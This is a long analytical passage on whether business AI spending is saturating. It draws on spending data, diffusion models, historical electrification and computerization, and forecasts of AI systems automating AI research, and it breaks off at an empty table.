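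One month is a short trial, and the top 1% of firms were spending more per employee in October than in July. The most capable models' share of spending also rose in October, from 67.7% to 69.5%. The Fable 5 figures suggest that most firms won't pay double for a moderate improvement, but they don't show what firms would pay for a large one.

### A few similar customers

The industry's revenue is fragile because it is concentrated in a few customers. On Ramp, 1% of businesses provide 80% of the business revenue that goes to OpenAI and Anthropic. If the same is true of all the two companies' business revenue, and those firms stop increasing their spending, the other 99% would have to spend six times as much for the total to double.

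Those firms are also highly correlated, according to Kharazian. Most are venture-backed, and venture capital links them to their suppliers too. 许's *AI交易裂缝扩大*, a Chinese report on the same data, gives an example. The investment firm Coatue co-led a $2.3 billion funding round for the maker of the coding tool Cursor, then a $30 billion round for Anthropic, which sells tokens to Cursor. If venture funding dried up, many of the heaviest users would cut back at the same time.

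That would look like saturation in the data even if every engineer still wanted more tokens. So concentration is good evidence that revenue could fall suddenly, but weaker evidence of where the ceiling is.

Estimates of concentration depend on whose customers a source covers. The research firm YipitData, which 许 also cites, found that the top 1% of Anthropic's customers provided 46% of its revenue in August, well below Ramp's 80% for the two companies together. That share was up from 25% a year earlier, so Anthropic was becoming more dependent on its largest customers.

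Kharazian also claims that spending is failing to spread beyond technology, finance and technical services, and that growth at the median firm is relatively sluggish. Ramp's own figures make the second claim less clear. Monthly spending per employee at the median firm rose 37%, from $11.95 in July to $16.32 in October, about as fast as at the top 1%, though Ramp may since have revised the July figure. The pessimism is easier to understand in dollar terms, since the median firm added a little over $4 per employee while the top 1% added more than $2,000.

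Whether this matters depends on whether the median firm will come to look like the top 1%, a question Ramp raises. Citadel Securities doubted in June that it would. According to Roytburg, Citadel saw a split between frontier AI, which a few technology-heavy companies can afford, and the everyday AI that the rest of the economy uses.

### Faster coding without many more releases

In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) add an explanation of why gains in coding might run out. They divide software work into deciding what to build, building it and delivering it. AI speeds up building enormously, but it helps much less with deciding, which requires knowledge of users, markets and the organization's priorities, or with delivering, because people have to check the product and answer for it.

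They cite a study of 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, in which AI agents led to an eightfold increase in lines of code but only 30% more releases. A simple calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose execution takes a share x of the time behind each release, and AI makes it eight times as fast. The rest takes as long as before, so output rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − x + x/8)

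This equals 1.3 when x is about 26%. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a review in which the share of developers' time spent coding ranged from 9% to 61% across studies. Even if AI made execution instant, a developer who had spent 26% of their time on it could deliver only about 35% more. A better coding model can do little for a team that has already reached that limit.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar bottleneck with a stronger research design. They compared how output changed at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, using 300 million work events, including code changes and calendar entries. Coding productivity rose, but the gains did not fully reach software output. With AI agents, the obstacle was code review, which took longer, drew more comments and sent a larger share of changes back for revision.

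The most useful evidence for the best-case argument is that AI overwhelmed code reviewers even though engineers have automated tests. Lawyers and accountants have no test suite, so checking AI's work should take up a larger share of the time it saves them.

Narayanan and Kapoor extend their conclusion to other fields, writing that most professions are probably "even more cushioned" than software, which has few regulatory barriers. But they mean cushioned against job losses. Their view of use is nearly the opposite of the slowdown view, because they think any ceiling on demand for code is far off, since people buy far more software when it gets cheaper. An eightfold increase in code for 30% more releases is consistent with both views. Use can grow enormously while its value grows modestly, and firms may eventually stop paying for use that adds little value.

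### Does the conclusion follow?

People who infer a general slowdown from coding must assume that AI use in coding is flattening for a reason other sectors share, but they rarely say so. Several possible reasons are specific to coding or have little to do with a ceiling on use.

Coding could flatten first because it started first. If two sectors have the same ceiling and follow logistic curves with k = 1 per year, but one starts 4.4 years later, the late sector will be at 10% of the ceiling when the early one reaches 90%. The best-case argument predicts flat use in coding and low use elsewhere, but a later start elsewhere would produce the same pattern.

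The number of developers also matters. Suppose 2 million developers reach a ceiling of $1,000 a month each, and 20 million other office workers later reach a ceiling of $200 each. Each office worker spends a fifth as much as a developer, in line with the best-case argument, but the office workers spend $48 billion a year in total, compared with $24 billion for the developers. Early saturation in a small group is therefore weak evidence about total spending.

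Falling prices are a third explanation for weak spending on coding. Kharazian himself reports that engineering teams' usage keeps rising even as their spending falters, so their token use has not saturated. Lower prices hold down spending on coding, but they also make AI worthwhile for more tasks in other sectors.

Those who expect a slowdown can answer each of these points. They can reply to the point about delay that the bills are due soon. Flight regards the mismatch in timing as the more serious challenge to AI investment, because the spending comes first and the full gains from adoption arrive over decades. The Economist's requirement also has a deadline, and a sector that takes off in 2035 will not help to meet it. This is a good reply about the finances of the AI companies, but it concedes that the ceilings in other sectors may be high.

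Kharazian responds to the argument from numbers that the newer users may never need the expensive models. Customer service teams have become the main source of recent growth, rising from 0.8% of the spending Ramp can sort by department in June to 13.3% in October, but their growth has not matched engineering's early in the year. A support chatbot can also run on a cheap, fast model, so even many more users might not replace what engineers pay if each pays a small fraction of the price.

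Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argues that demand for computing may be unlimited only when computing is almost free. After a 41% fall in price, volume has to rise 69% to keep spending level. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in September that she wanted to move business customers from paying for tokens to paying for completed work, which would let OpenAI keep more of the savings when computing gets cheaper.

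The review bottleneck is harder to dismiss, because other professions also check work and have fewer tools for doing so. If review is what holds coding back, the best-case argument has a cause that other professions share, at least with current AI models. But The Economist says other uses "may well accelerate" as models improve and companies grow more comfortable handing tasks to agents.

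## The case that growth passes from coding to slower sectors

In the handoff view, growth in other sectors replaces the growth lost as coding saturates. Total AI adoption is the sum of many sector curves, each with its own ceiling, speed and starting date, so it can keep rising for years after the first sector flattens. Whether later sectors make up for the slowdown in coding depends on how big they are, how fast they adopt AI and when they start.

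### Adding up sector curves

If every sector follows a logistic curve, total adoption at time t is

N(t) = Σ Mᵢ / (1 + e^(−kᵢ(t − tᵢ)))

Here Mᵢ is the ceiling of sector i, kᵢ is its speed and tᵢ is its inflection point. The ceilings must be in a unit that adds up across sectors, such as dollars or tokens.

If adoption in a sector follows a logistic curve with rate constant k and ceiling M, it grows by at most kM/4 a year. A sector with a quarter of coding's rate constant would therefore need four times coding's ceiling to match coding's peak annual growth.

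Suppose coding has a ceiling of 100 (say, billions of dollars of yearly spending), a speed of k = 2 and an inflection point in year 0. All other sectors form a slower group with a ceiling of 400, a speed of k = 0.5 and an inflection point in year 6. Each adds 50 a year when it is growing fastest. In the last column of the table, the slower group's inflection point is in year 2 instead.

| Year | Added by coding | Added by the slower group | Total added | Total added if the slower group peaks in year 2 |
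|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 9.0 | 59.0 | 89.3 |
| 1 | 21.0 | 14.0 | 35.0 | 68.0 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 21.0 | 24.5 | 53.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 29.8 | 30.3 | 47.5 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 39.3 | 39.4 | 39.4 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 47.0 | 47.0 | 29.8 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 21.0 |

In the original example, total additions fall 58% between year 0 and year 2. If they kept shrinking by 30% a year, as they did between years 1 and 2, adoption would level off a little above 200, far below the true ceiling of 500. An analyst who saw only the total would report a general slowdown in year 2 and a handoff in year 6, although neither group's curve had changed in between. Adoption rose throughout, from 69 in year 0 to 146 in year 2 and 300 in year 6.

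The dip comes from the delay between the two groups. When the slower group peaks in year 2, additions decline steadily and never recover, even though that group still reaches 400. With a three-year delay, additions fall to about 50, stay there from year 2 to year 3, and then decline.

The size of the later sectors matters more than the dip for anyone who needs the revenue. If the slower group's ceiling were 200 instead of 400, additions would recover to only 25 a year, half of coding's peak. The slower sectors are also unlikely to grow on the same schedule. If the 400 is split among four sectors with ceilings of 100 each and inflection points in years 3, 5, 7 and 9, the trough is a little shallower, at about 28, but additions never get back above 38 because the sectors peak in different years.

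In this example, separate figures for each group would settle the question much earlier than the total does. The slower group's additions more than double between year 0 and year 2, while total additions fall sharply. Real data are harder to interpret because early growth is a poor guide to where adoption will level off. If growth were passing from coding to slower sectors, we would expect rapid growth in customer service or law at this stage, but a sector with a low ceiling could grow just as fast for a while.

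### Successive generations and stacked waves

The sum treats sectors as independent. Forecasters have mostly studied overlapping curves in a different setting, where a new product takes customers from an old one. Langrené and colleagues trace these substitution models to Mansfield and to a 1971 model by Fisher and Pry. In 1987, Norton and Bass combined substitution with the Bass model in *A Diffusion Theory Model of Adoption and Substitution for Successive Generations*.

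Take two generations of a product. F₁ and F₂ are the shares of eventual adopters that each has reached, and F₂ is zero until the second generation launches. The first generation's ceiling is m₁, and m₂ is the number of extra buyers whom only the second generation attracts. The numbers using each are

S₁ = m₁F₁(1 − F₂)

S₂ = F₂(m₂ + m₁F₁)

The product m₁F₁F₂ is the number of people who have moved from the old generation to the new one. It lowers S₁ and raises S₂ by the same amount. *Emergence of Scaling in Complex Substitutive Systems* (2017) notes that without such terms, each generation would follow an ordinary Bass curve.

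For example, let m₁ be 100 and m₂ be 50, with the first generation at 90% of its potential and the second at 40%. The old product then has 54 users and the new one has 56. Of those 56, 36 came from the old product, so the new one has brought in 20 people.

Adding the two equations gives m₁F₁ + m₂F₂, so the switching cancels and the total is again a sum of two curves. The number of users can therefore keep growing only if m₂, the group the old product could never reach, is large. Engineers who move from code suggestions to coding agents may spend a lot more, but they don't add to the number of adopters. A law firm that starts using AI does, and it takes no customers from coding tools.

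The model doesn't separate people who already owned the old generation from people who would have bought it but went straight to the new one. *A Generalized Norton–Bass Model for Multigeneration Diffusion* adds this distinction, which matters for revenue because a customer who upgrades adds only the difference between the old bill and the new one, while a newcomer adds the whole bill.

Suppliers also influence when the next curve begins. In *Timing, diffusion, and substitution of successive generations of technological innovations*, Mahajan and Muller (1996) studied IBM's mainframe computers and concluded that a firm should launch a new generation either as soon as it is ready or much later, when the previous one has matured. A firm that waits may deliberately pause growth.

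In *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)*, Barr (2026) scores a firm's AI adoption from 0 to 10 and models the score as the sum of three logistic curves. Barr argues that a single logistic curve underestimates a technology whose new versions keep opening up new uses, because its ceiling is fixed.

The first wave covers older machine learning and rule-based automation, with a ceiling of 4.0 points, a speed of 0.38 a month and a midpoint at month 18. The second wave is generative and agentic AI, with a ceiling of 3.5 points, a speed of 0.42 a month and a midpoint at month 36. The third is autonomous systems, with a ceiling of 2.5 points, a speed of 0.32 a month and a midpoint at month 60.

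By the kM/4 rule, growth in the three waves peaks at about 0.38, 0.37 and 0.20 points a month, so the third peak is little more than half the first. Each wave goes from 10% to 90% of its ceiling in about a year, but successive midpoints are 18 and 24 months apart. Growth therefore falls to about a fifth of its first peak around month 27, and to about 7% of its second peak around month 47. On these parameters, a firm's progress would nearly stop twice on the way to the top of the scale.

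The parameters have very little support. They describe generations of technology inside one firm, so they aren't direct evidence of how growth passes from one sector to another. The scores come from a rubric that Barr applied to company filings. The backtest finds a rank correlation of 0.82 between ten firms' scores in 2021 and the change in their profit margins over the next two years, but Barr describes this as directional evidence and acknowledges that the test period overlaps with the calibration data. Ranking firms by score also doesn't test when the waves arrive. The paper gives two figures for the third wave's speed, 30% below the second's in the text and 24% below in the parameter table. Barr's equation is a reasonable way to write down the idea of stacked waves, but the numbers aren't reliable enough for forecasting.

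### Electricity in factories, homes and farms

Better evidence comes from earlier general-purpose technologies, which spread to most sectors, keep improving and lead to further inventions. Helpman and Trajtenberg, in *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, model one that sectors adopt in turn. Each sector's adoption sets off a two-phase cycle in the economy, and sustained growth begins only after every sector has adopted the technology, so the theory suggests pauses before then.

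Electricity fits the theory only in part. The figures below for American factories come from Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing*. The percentages are electric motors' share of total factory horsepower.

| Year | Electric motors, million horsepower | Share of factory power |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 1909 | 4.6 | 25% |
| 1919 | 15.6 | 55% |
| 1929 | 33.8 | 82% |

Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, compared electricity's share of power across 15 manufacturing industries and were struck by how evenly it spread. Printing led at first, and the gap between industries was widest around 1919, but all of them adopted at roughly the same time, and net adoption levelled off from about 1929. In terms of the two-sector example, the industries' inflection points were so close together that their curves merged into one. Factory electrification therefore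 reached every industry without any visible handoff between them.

The table also shows why it matters whether growth is measured in share or in horsepower. Motors' share of factory power rose slightly less in the 1920s than in the 1910s, but total factory power grew so fast that motors added 18 million horsepower in the 1920s, compared with 11 million in the decade before. Motor sellers would have had their best decade yet as the share approached its limit.

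Factories also changed how they used the motors, in three stages that Devine describes in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*. They first used one large motor to turn the long overhead shafts that steam engines had turned. Then they gave each group of machines a smaller motor, and finally they put a motor on every machine, which let them arrange the machines in the order of the work. Output per hour in manufacturing grew 1.3% a year before 1919 and 3.1% a year afterwards, and Devine argues that the new layouts contributed strongly to the faster growth. Much of the value of electricity thus came late, from deeper use in sectors that had already adopted it.

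Household electrification is a clearer case of one group following another. According to Gizmodo's *How the 1920s Thought Electricity Would Transform Farms*, 35% of American households had electricity in 1920 and nearly 68% in 1929. Jovanovic and Rousseau's series then plateaus for a few years before rising again. A forecaster in 1932 could easily have put the ceiling at 70%.

That average combined two very different groups. The Richmond Fed reports that by 1930 nearly nine in ten urban and nonfarm rural homes had electricity, compared with about one in ten farms. *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification* (Lewis and Severnini, 2017) puts the share of farm households with electricity at under 10% in 1930 and nearly 100% in 1960. The late group reached almost the same ceiling as the early one, so a forecast based on the plateau would have been badly wrong.

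But the farms could not bring back the growth of the 1920s. Judging by the household figures, farms were roughly a quarter of all homes, so wiring them all added only about 20 points to the national rate over three decades. The 1920s had added 33 points in nine years. Farms were too few and too slow to meet the kM/4 condition. They also didn't get electricity on their own, since the federal government set up the Rural Electrification Administration in 1935 to bring them power. The plateau may owe as much to falling incomes as to saturation, because the Depression began just as the city market was filling up.

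### Computers across industries

Computers spread much less evenly. Jovanovic and Rousseau measured computer equipment and software as a share of the capital stock in 62 sectors. The share had passed 5% in six sectors by 1975, while some others didn't adopt computers in any substantial way until after 1985. Growth in the economy-wide share kept accelerating until about 1997, and Jovanovic and Rousseau saw no sign of a slowdown in their data, which run to 2003, more than three decades after the invention of the microprocessor in 1971.

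This is the best historical support for the claim that unequal sectors can keep a technology growing for a long time. It is weaker evidence that growth passes from early sectors to later ones, because the early sectors don't seem to have stopped growing first. The ranking of sectors hardly changed between 1991 and 2001 (rank correlation 0.91), so the heaviest users mostly stayed ahead while the others reached the leaders' earlier levels.

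Falling prices probably explain part of the long rise. The price of computers relative to consumer goods fell by a factor of about 10,000, compared with about 10 for electricity. In a threshold model, falling costs raise the ceiling in both early and late sectors. Jovanovic and Rousseau suggest that they can also delay adoption, because a buyer who expects a much cheaper machine next year has a reason to wait. This reason is weaker for AI, since most customers pay for tokens or monthly subscriptions and lose little by starting before the next price cut. It is stronger for costs a firm cannot recover, such as rebuilding its software around one AI system.

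The productivity gains from computers came years after the spending on them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption*, reports an analysis of computers' effect on productivity across industries by Elsie Peng of Goldman Sachs. Computers modestly reduced productivity for the first four years. The gains became statistically significant only after eight years and peaked in year 12, at about 0.6 percentage points. The industries that gained the most were those that had put the most into redesigning how they worked, not the earliest adopters. If ChatGPT's launch in 2022 corresponds to the personal computer's arrival on the market in 1981, the gains from AI would start around 2030 and peak around 2034.

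This schedule is awkward for the handoff view, because AI companies need the revenue by about 2030. But the schedule is for productivity gains, and computer sellers didn't have to wait for those. Investment in the technology was already rising sharply across most industries in the early 1980s, when the measured gains were still negative or absent. Slower sectors could likewise start paying for AI years before it makes them more productive. The risk for AI companies is that customers lose patience, since it is easier to cancel a subscription than to give up on a computer they already own.

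### Shrinking diffusion times

Technologies now spread faster than electricity or computers did. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* fitted a trend to the spread of household technologies in the United States, in which the time to reach 70% of households fell from about 40 years in 1900 to about 17 in 2000. Extended to 2022, the trend predicts that a new technology will reach 10% of households in about 8 years, 50% in 12 and 70% in 13.

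ChatGPT spread even faster. About 10% of Americans used it weekly just under two years after its launch, and 30% did roughly six months later.

Faster diffusion helps the handoff by shortening the delay before a late sector takes off and lowering the ceiling it needs. If the slower group in the example spread at k = 1 instead of 0.5, a ceiling of 200 would match coding's peak. Epoch AI's predicted times to 10% and 70% imply a speed of about 0.6 a year for a technology that eventually reaches everyone, so the example's 0.5 is close to what household history would suggest. ChatGPT's jump from 10% to 30% implies a speed of about 2.7, faster than coding in the example.

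ChatGPT's speed is a poor guide to the slower sectors, though, because an insurer has to connect AI to its claims system and decide who is responsible for its errors, whereas anyone can open a chatbot. Epoch AI's trend also includes only technologies that reached 70% of households, which leaves out the failures and, because the data end in 2005, the internet. Epoch AI acknowledges that it compares households with individuals. Most importantly for a revenue forecast, the trend measures how widely a technology is used, so ChatGPT's free users count in full even though they pay nothing.

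### Late successors and missing ones

Marketing researchers have studied what happens when a product saturates its first group of buyers before the next group is ready. Goldenberg, Libai and colleagues (2006), in *Blazing Saddles*, split a market into early and mainstream buyers and gave each its own Bass equation. The early group follows the usual model. Mainstream buyers imitate each other and, much more weakly, the early group. If Nᵢ and Nₘ are the sizes of the early and mainstream groups, I and M are the numbers in each who have adopted, and pₘ is the rate of independent adoption in the mainstream, then new mainstream adoption is

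dM/dt = (pₘ + qₘM/(Nᵢ + Nₘ) + qᵢₘI/(Nᵢ + Nₘ))(Nₘ − M)

The coefficient qᵢₘ measures how much the early group influences the mainstream. In the main illustration, qᵢₘ is 0.07, the coefficient for influence within the mainstream is 0.5, and the mainstream group is about five times as large as the early one. With these values, sales rise, dip and then climb to roughly three times the early group's peak. When fitted to American sales data for seven home electronics products, the model reproduced a real fall in sales for four: personal computers, video recorders, video games and cordless phones.

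A dip in adoption is less likely when early buyers have more influence on the mainstream. *Riding the Saddle* (Goldenberg, Libai and Muller, 2002) reports simulations in which more than half of new products had a dip when early buyers barely influenced mainstream buyers. Fewer than 5% had one when early buyers influenced mainstream buyers almost as much as mainstream buyers influenced each other. If AI spreads by imitation, growth will pass smoothly from coding to law and accounting only if lawyers and accountants copy programmers, which seems doubtful. Firms that respond only to their own costs and gains would not need programmers' example.

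In practice, sales of new products very often dip after takeoff. In *Getting a Grip on the Saddle*, Chandrasekaran and Tellis followed ten household products in 19 countries. They counted a dip whenever sales fell for at least two years to at least 10% below an earlier peak. Of the 156 combinations of product and country in which sales had taken off, 148 had a dip. The dips began on average nine years after takeoff, when about 30% of households owned the product. Sales later passed their old peak in 120 of the 148 cases, or 81%.

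So a fall in sales, even a deep one, is usually temporary, which gives the handoff view some support. But the recoveries took eight years on average, and sales fell 29% along the way. If AI spending peaked in 2026 and recovered on that schedule, it would pass its old peak in about 2034, too late for investors who need revenue to grow several times over by 2030. The sales data also include replacement purchases, so some of the recoveries may reflect families replacing old refrigerators rather than new groups of buyers.

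In the other 28 cases, sales had not recovered when the data ended in 2008. DVD players recovered in only one of the ten countries where their sales dipped. Many of those dips were still recent, so some may have ended later. Video recorders in Spain and Portugal are a clearer failure. Their sales grew a little after the first fall but never regained their peak, and were declining again by the end of the data. About 11% of information and entertainment products never recover, according to the statistical model, compared with close to zero for kitchen and laundry products. AI tools change much faster than refrigerators, so information and entertainment products are probably the better comparison.

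Recessions made a dip more likely for kitchen and laundry products but had no clear effect on electronics, where dips tended to come at the gap between early and mainstream buyers. Bursts of patenting, the study's measure of technological change, made dips more likely in both groups, perhaps because buyers wait when they expect something better. The bursts also made recovery more likely for electronics. This is mildly good news for AI, where new models arrive every few months, though a dip in AI spending could also come from customers waiting for the next release.

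Investors can also disrupt a handoff by moving too early. In Roman and Bertolotti's model of linked ceilings, coding's lead would raise its neighbors' ceilings. When they add supply, demand and investment to the model, too much investment or too strong a link between technologies produces chaotic booms and busts. The model is theoretical and gives no threshold for "too much" that anyone could apply to data centers. But it shows that new markets alone don't prevent a crash.

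The mobile phone market has few new groups left to reach. AdExchanger's *Do I Really Need That New Smartphone?* (2020) reported that worldwide shipments had been falling for several years, largely because most people already had a phone and prices had risen. The forecast for 2020, worsened by the pandemic, was 1.57 billion phones, fewer than in 2011. AI companies still have new groups to reach, since most American businesses have not yet adopted AI.

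## The case that automating AI research raises the ceilings

AI companies spend heavily on making AI more capable and cheaper, which would raise the ceilings that the slowdown and handoff arguments treat as fixed. Forecasters who expect only a pause think AI systems will soon do much of the research behind these improvements.

### AI research as an early adopter

AI research is largely software work. Researchers think of a change to a training method, write code for an experiment, run it on a cluster of chips and study the results. AI agents suit this work for some of the same reasons they suit other coding, including that the work is easy to test.

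According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff wrote code and documents themselves until 2023, then began copying short snippets from chatbots. From 2025 they had agents that could write and edit entire files.

Unlike other early adopters, an AI company that uses AI for research gets better or cheaper AI, which it can sell to every sector and use in its next round of research. A law firm that drafts contracts with AI produces more contracts, but this does little to improve the AI it will buy next year.

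Spending data largely exclude this use. When Anthropic's engineers run Claude, no customer pays for the tokens, so they appear in neither Ramp's index nor Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic also pays only what it costs to run the model, so it can profitably use AI on tasks that would be too expensive for an outside customer. Flat coding budgets on Ramp are therefore weak evidence that use has saturated inside AI companies.

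### A ceiling that moves

To let the ceiling change, replace the fixed M in the logistic equation with one that depends on A, which stands for how capable and how cheap the best available AI is:

dN/dt = kN(1 − N/M(A))

Suppose use in a sector has reached 90 and the ceiling is 100. The bracket equals 0.1, so use grows at a rate of 0.1k. If better models raise the ceiling to 200, the bracket becomes 0.55 and use grows 5.5 times faster. With k = 2, the speed of coding in the earlier two-sector example, use rises by 99 a year instead of 18. That is almost twice the fastest growth possible under the old ceiling.

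But if the ceiling doubled only once, growth would soon fade again. With k = 2, use would reach 90% of the new ceiling in about 1.2 years. Growth lasts only if the ceiling keeps rising. If the ceiling grows at a steady rate g below k, use settles at a constant fraction of the ceiling, 1 − g/k, and also grows at rate g. For example, if the ceiling doubled every year (g = 0.69), use in a sector with k = 2 would settle at about 65% of the ceiling and also double every year.

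A sector with k = 0.5 couldn't keep up with that ceiling, because its use would grow at a rate of at most k and fall further behind each year. Research can therefore revive growth quickly in a fast sector like coding, but whether better models would raise use much in slow sectors depends on what is limiting use there.

A doubling like this is possible only for ceilings on depth, in tokens or dollars, once most firms in a sector use AI.

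Cheaper AI and better AI have different effects on spending. In the earlier example of a firm with 100 tasks, a price cut from $80 to $60 a task raised use but lowered spending. An upgrade that made AI worth $20 more on every task would raise use just as much but increase spending from about $6,700 to $7,800. If automated research mostly made AI cheaper, use could grow greatly without bringing AI companies the revenue they need.

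### The feedback loop

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) explain how automating AI research could speed up further AI research. The paper is from Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI.

The loop starts when AI systems can do all the research and development (R&D) work that people do at an AI company. The systems find better algorithms, training data or ways of connecting models to tools. These improvements let the company's existing chips run more copies of the AI, or more capable ones. These copies then find the next improvements. No step needs new chips, so the loop could run much faster than anyone can build chip factories.

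Diminishing returns work against the loop, because researchers find the easiest improvements first. Eth and Davidson compare the two effects in a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency doubles, so the same chips can run two researchers. The next doubling takes more papers, and how many more determines whether progress speeds up or slows down.

| Efficiency doubling | AI researchers at work | Papers needed, if the number triples each time | Months taken | Papers needed, if the number grows by half each time | Months taken |
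|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the one before, it takes 50% longer, and progress slows. If each needs only 50% more papers, it takes three quarters as long, so infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. That can't happen, and Eth and Davidson expect physical limits to slow progress at some point.

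They summarize the balance in one number, the returns to software R&D, or r. It is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research effort so far. One software doubling therefore needs 1/r doublings of effort, which multiplies the total effort by 2^(1/r). Because the AI workforce also doubles each time, every software doubling takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the previous one. If r is greater than 1, this factor is below 1 and progress accelerates. If r equals 1, progress is exponential, and if r is less than 1, it slows down. In the long run, the toy model's two cases correspond to r of about 0.63 and 1.7.

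Progress could still be fast for a while with r below 1. Suppose the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so all five together give about a 30-fold improvement in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson consider this roughly similar to the current yearly gain from better software, better chips and more spending combined. With r = 3, the next four doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

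So research would keep accelerating without new chips if and only if r > 1. The pause view doesn't depend on r > 1, because growth can resume as long as ceilings keep rising at a reasonable pace. But an r far below 1 would be a problem for that view, since the gains from automation would fade after a few doublings.

Eth and Davidson estimate r by comparing how fast AI software improves with how fast the number of researchers grows. They estimate that AI efficiency doubles about every six months and conclude that software probably improves faster than research effort grows, which implies that r is above 1. This evidence is rough because researchers also had much more computing power for their experiments each year, which may explain some of the progress attributed to them.

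Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* extends the model to include the size of the initial speed-up, the distance between today's software and the best possible software, and the losses when many researchers work in parallel.

### From automated coding to research taste

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, splits the process into stages. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) starts with the automation of coding. It estimates when this will happen by extrapolating the length of the coding tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The model adjusts the trend for slower growth in computing power and for the help AI already gives researchers.

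In the next stage, AI automates research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. This stage ends when an AI matches the best human researcher. After that, AI improves itself without human researchers. The model's simulations of this period range from superintelligence within months to progress that fizzles out and resumes only with more computing power.

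In the fastest scenarios, AI's research taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find, so progress accelerates even with no extra chips. The forecasters call this a taste-only singularity. It resembles the condition r > 1, but it depends on the quality of the AI researchers' choices. Further gains in coding matter less and less at this stage because computing power limits how many experiments a company can run. The model therefore implies that coding could saturate inside an AI company well before research does.

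Forecasts of when coding will be fully automated have moved a lot. The milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The December 2025 model put it three to five years later than the group's April 2025 model had. About three months after the December model came out, two of the forecasters moved their median dates earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland from early 2032 to mid-2030.

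The forecasters cited rapid growth in METR's measurements and in the use of coding agents. Claude Code had reached a revenue run rate of more than $2.5 billion by early February, nine months after its release. Their evidence for earlier automation therefore included the same boom in coding revenue that slowed later in the year. If spending slowed because prices fell, as Ramp's data on token volume suggest, the revision still holds. If it slowed because customers found the agents less useful than they had hoped, the forecasters may have set their new dates too early.

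The forecasters are also very unsure. In December, Lifland gave a 10% chance that automated coding would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive until 2085 or later. He gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow within three years of automated coding.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is more confident. In May 2026, he put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). That date is about six months after Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding alone. Even on Clark's schedule, AI companies would have only two years to turn higher ceilings into revenue before the end of the decade, when The Economist's $2.5 trillion is due.

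### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic reported that Claude wrote 80% of the company's code by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The share passed 90% in September, as Infobae reported from an October securities filing.

The share of code written by AI can't rise much further, because it can't pass 100%. It was also never a good guide to the speed of research. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, noted in late 2025 that Anthropic's employees estimated their speed-up at only 20% to 40%, even though AI was probably writing most of the code they committed.

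The share of research that AI leads has much more room to grow. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's R&D work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. A logistic curve through those two figures with a ceiling of 100% would pass 90% in early 2027. But a curve with a ceiling of 40% fits equally well and would be nearly flat by November. The estimate also depends on how Anthropic's own models judged who led each piece of work.

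The most relevant measure for the ceilings is how much AI speeds up research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic's August risk report describes the company's AI research as significantly faster because of AI, but probably not yet twice as fast.

Redwood Research worked out what progress would look like if Anthropic's forecast of Nobel-level AI by early 2027 came true, and gave the forecast a 6% chance. On that path, research engineers would be working about five times as fast by September 2026. Research as a whole would still less than double in speed if engineering takes up less than about 60% of research time, because the work that AI doesn't speed up limits the total gain, as it does for software releases. Near-complete automation of coding could therefore produce only a modest speed-up in research.

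Anthropic told investors in the October prospectus for its share sale, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that it plans to go much further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, identifies the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI. In his reading, Anthropic also claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

In a revised prospectus a week later, Anthropic warned that future models may imminently meet its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A*). No current model has met it.

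These documents are better evidence of Anthropic's strategy than of how soon it will work. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a listed risk need not be likely. A company selling shares also gains if investors believe faster progress is close.

### Limited computing power for experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and more researchers don't produce more chips. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett make this objection in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They accept that software progress on a fixed stock of chips would have about an even chance of accelerating if research effort were the only input. But they think research probably needs both effort and experiments, and that each is worth less without the other.

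Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If effort L and experiments K matter equally, a standard formula for research output is

Q = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Epoch AI has no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it uses an estimate of 0.7 for labor and capital in American manufacturing. The table applies the formula with K held fixed to show how much the pace of research rises as AI adds research effort.

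| Research effort | Pace of research if σ = 0.7 | Pace of research if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
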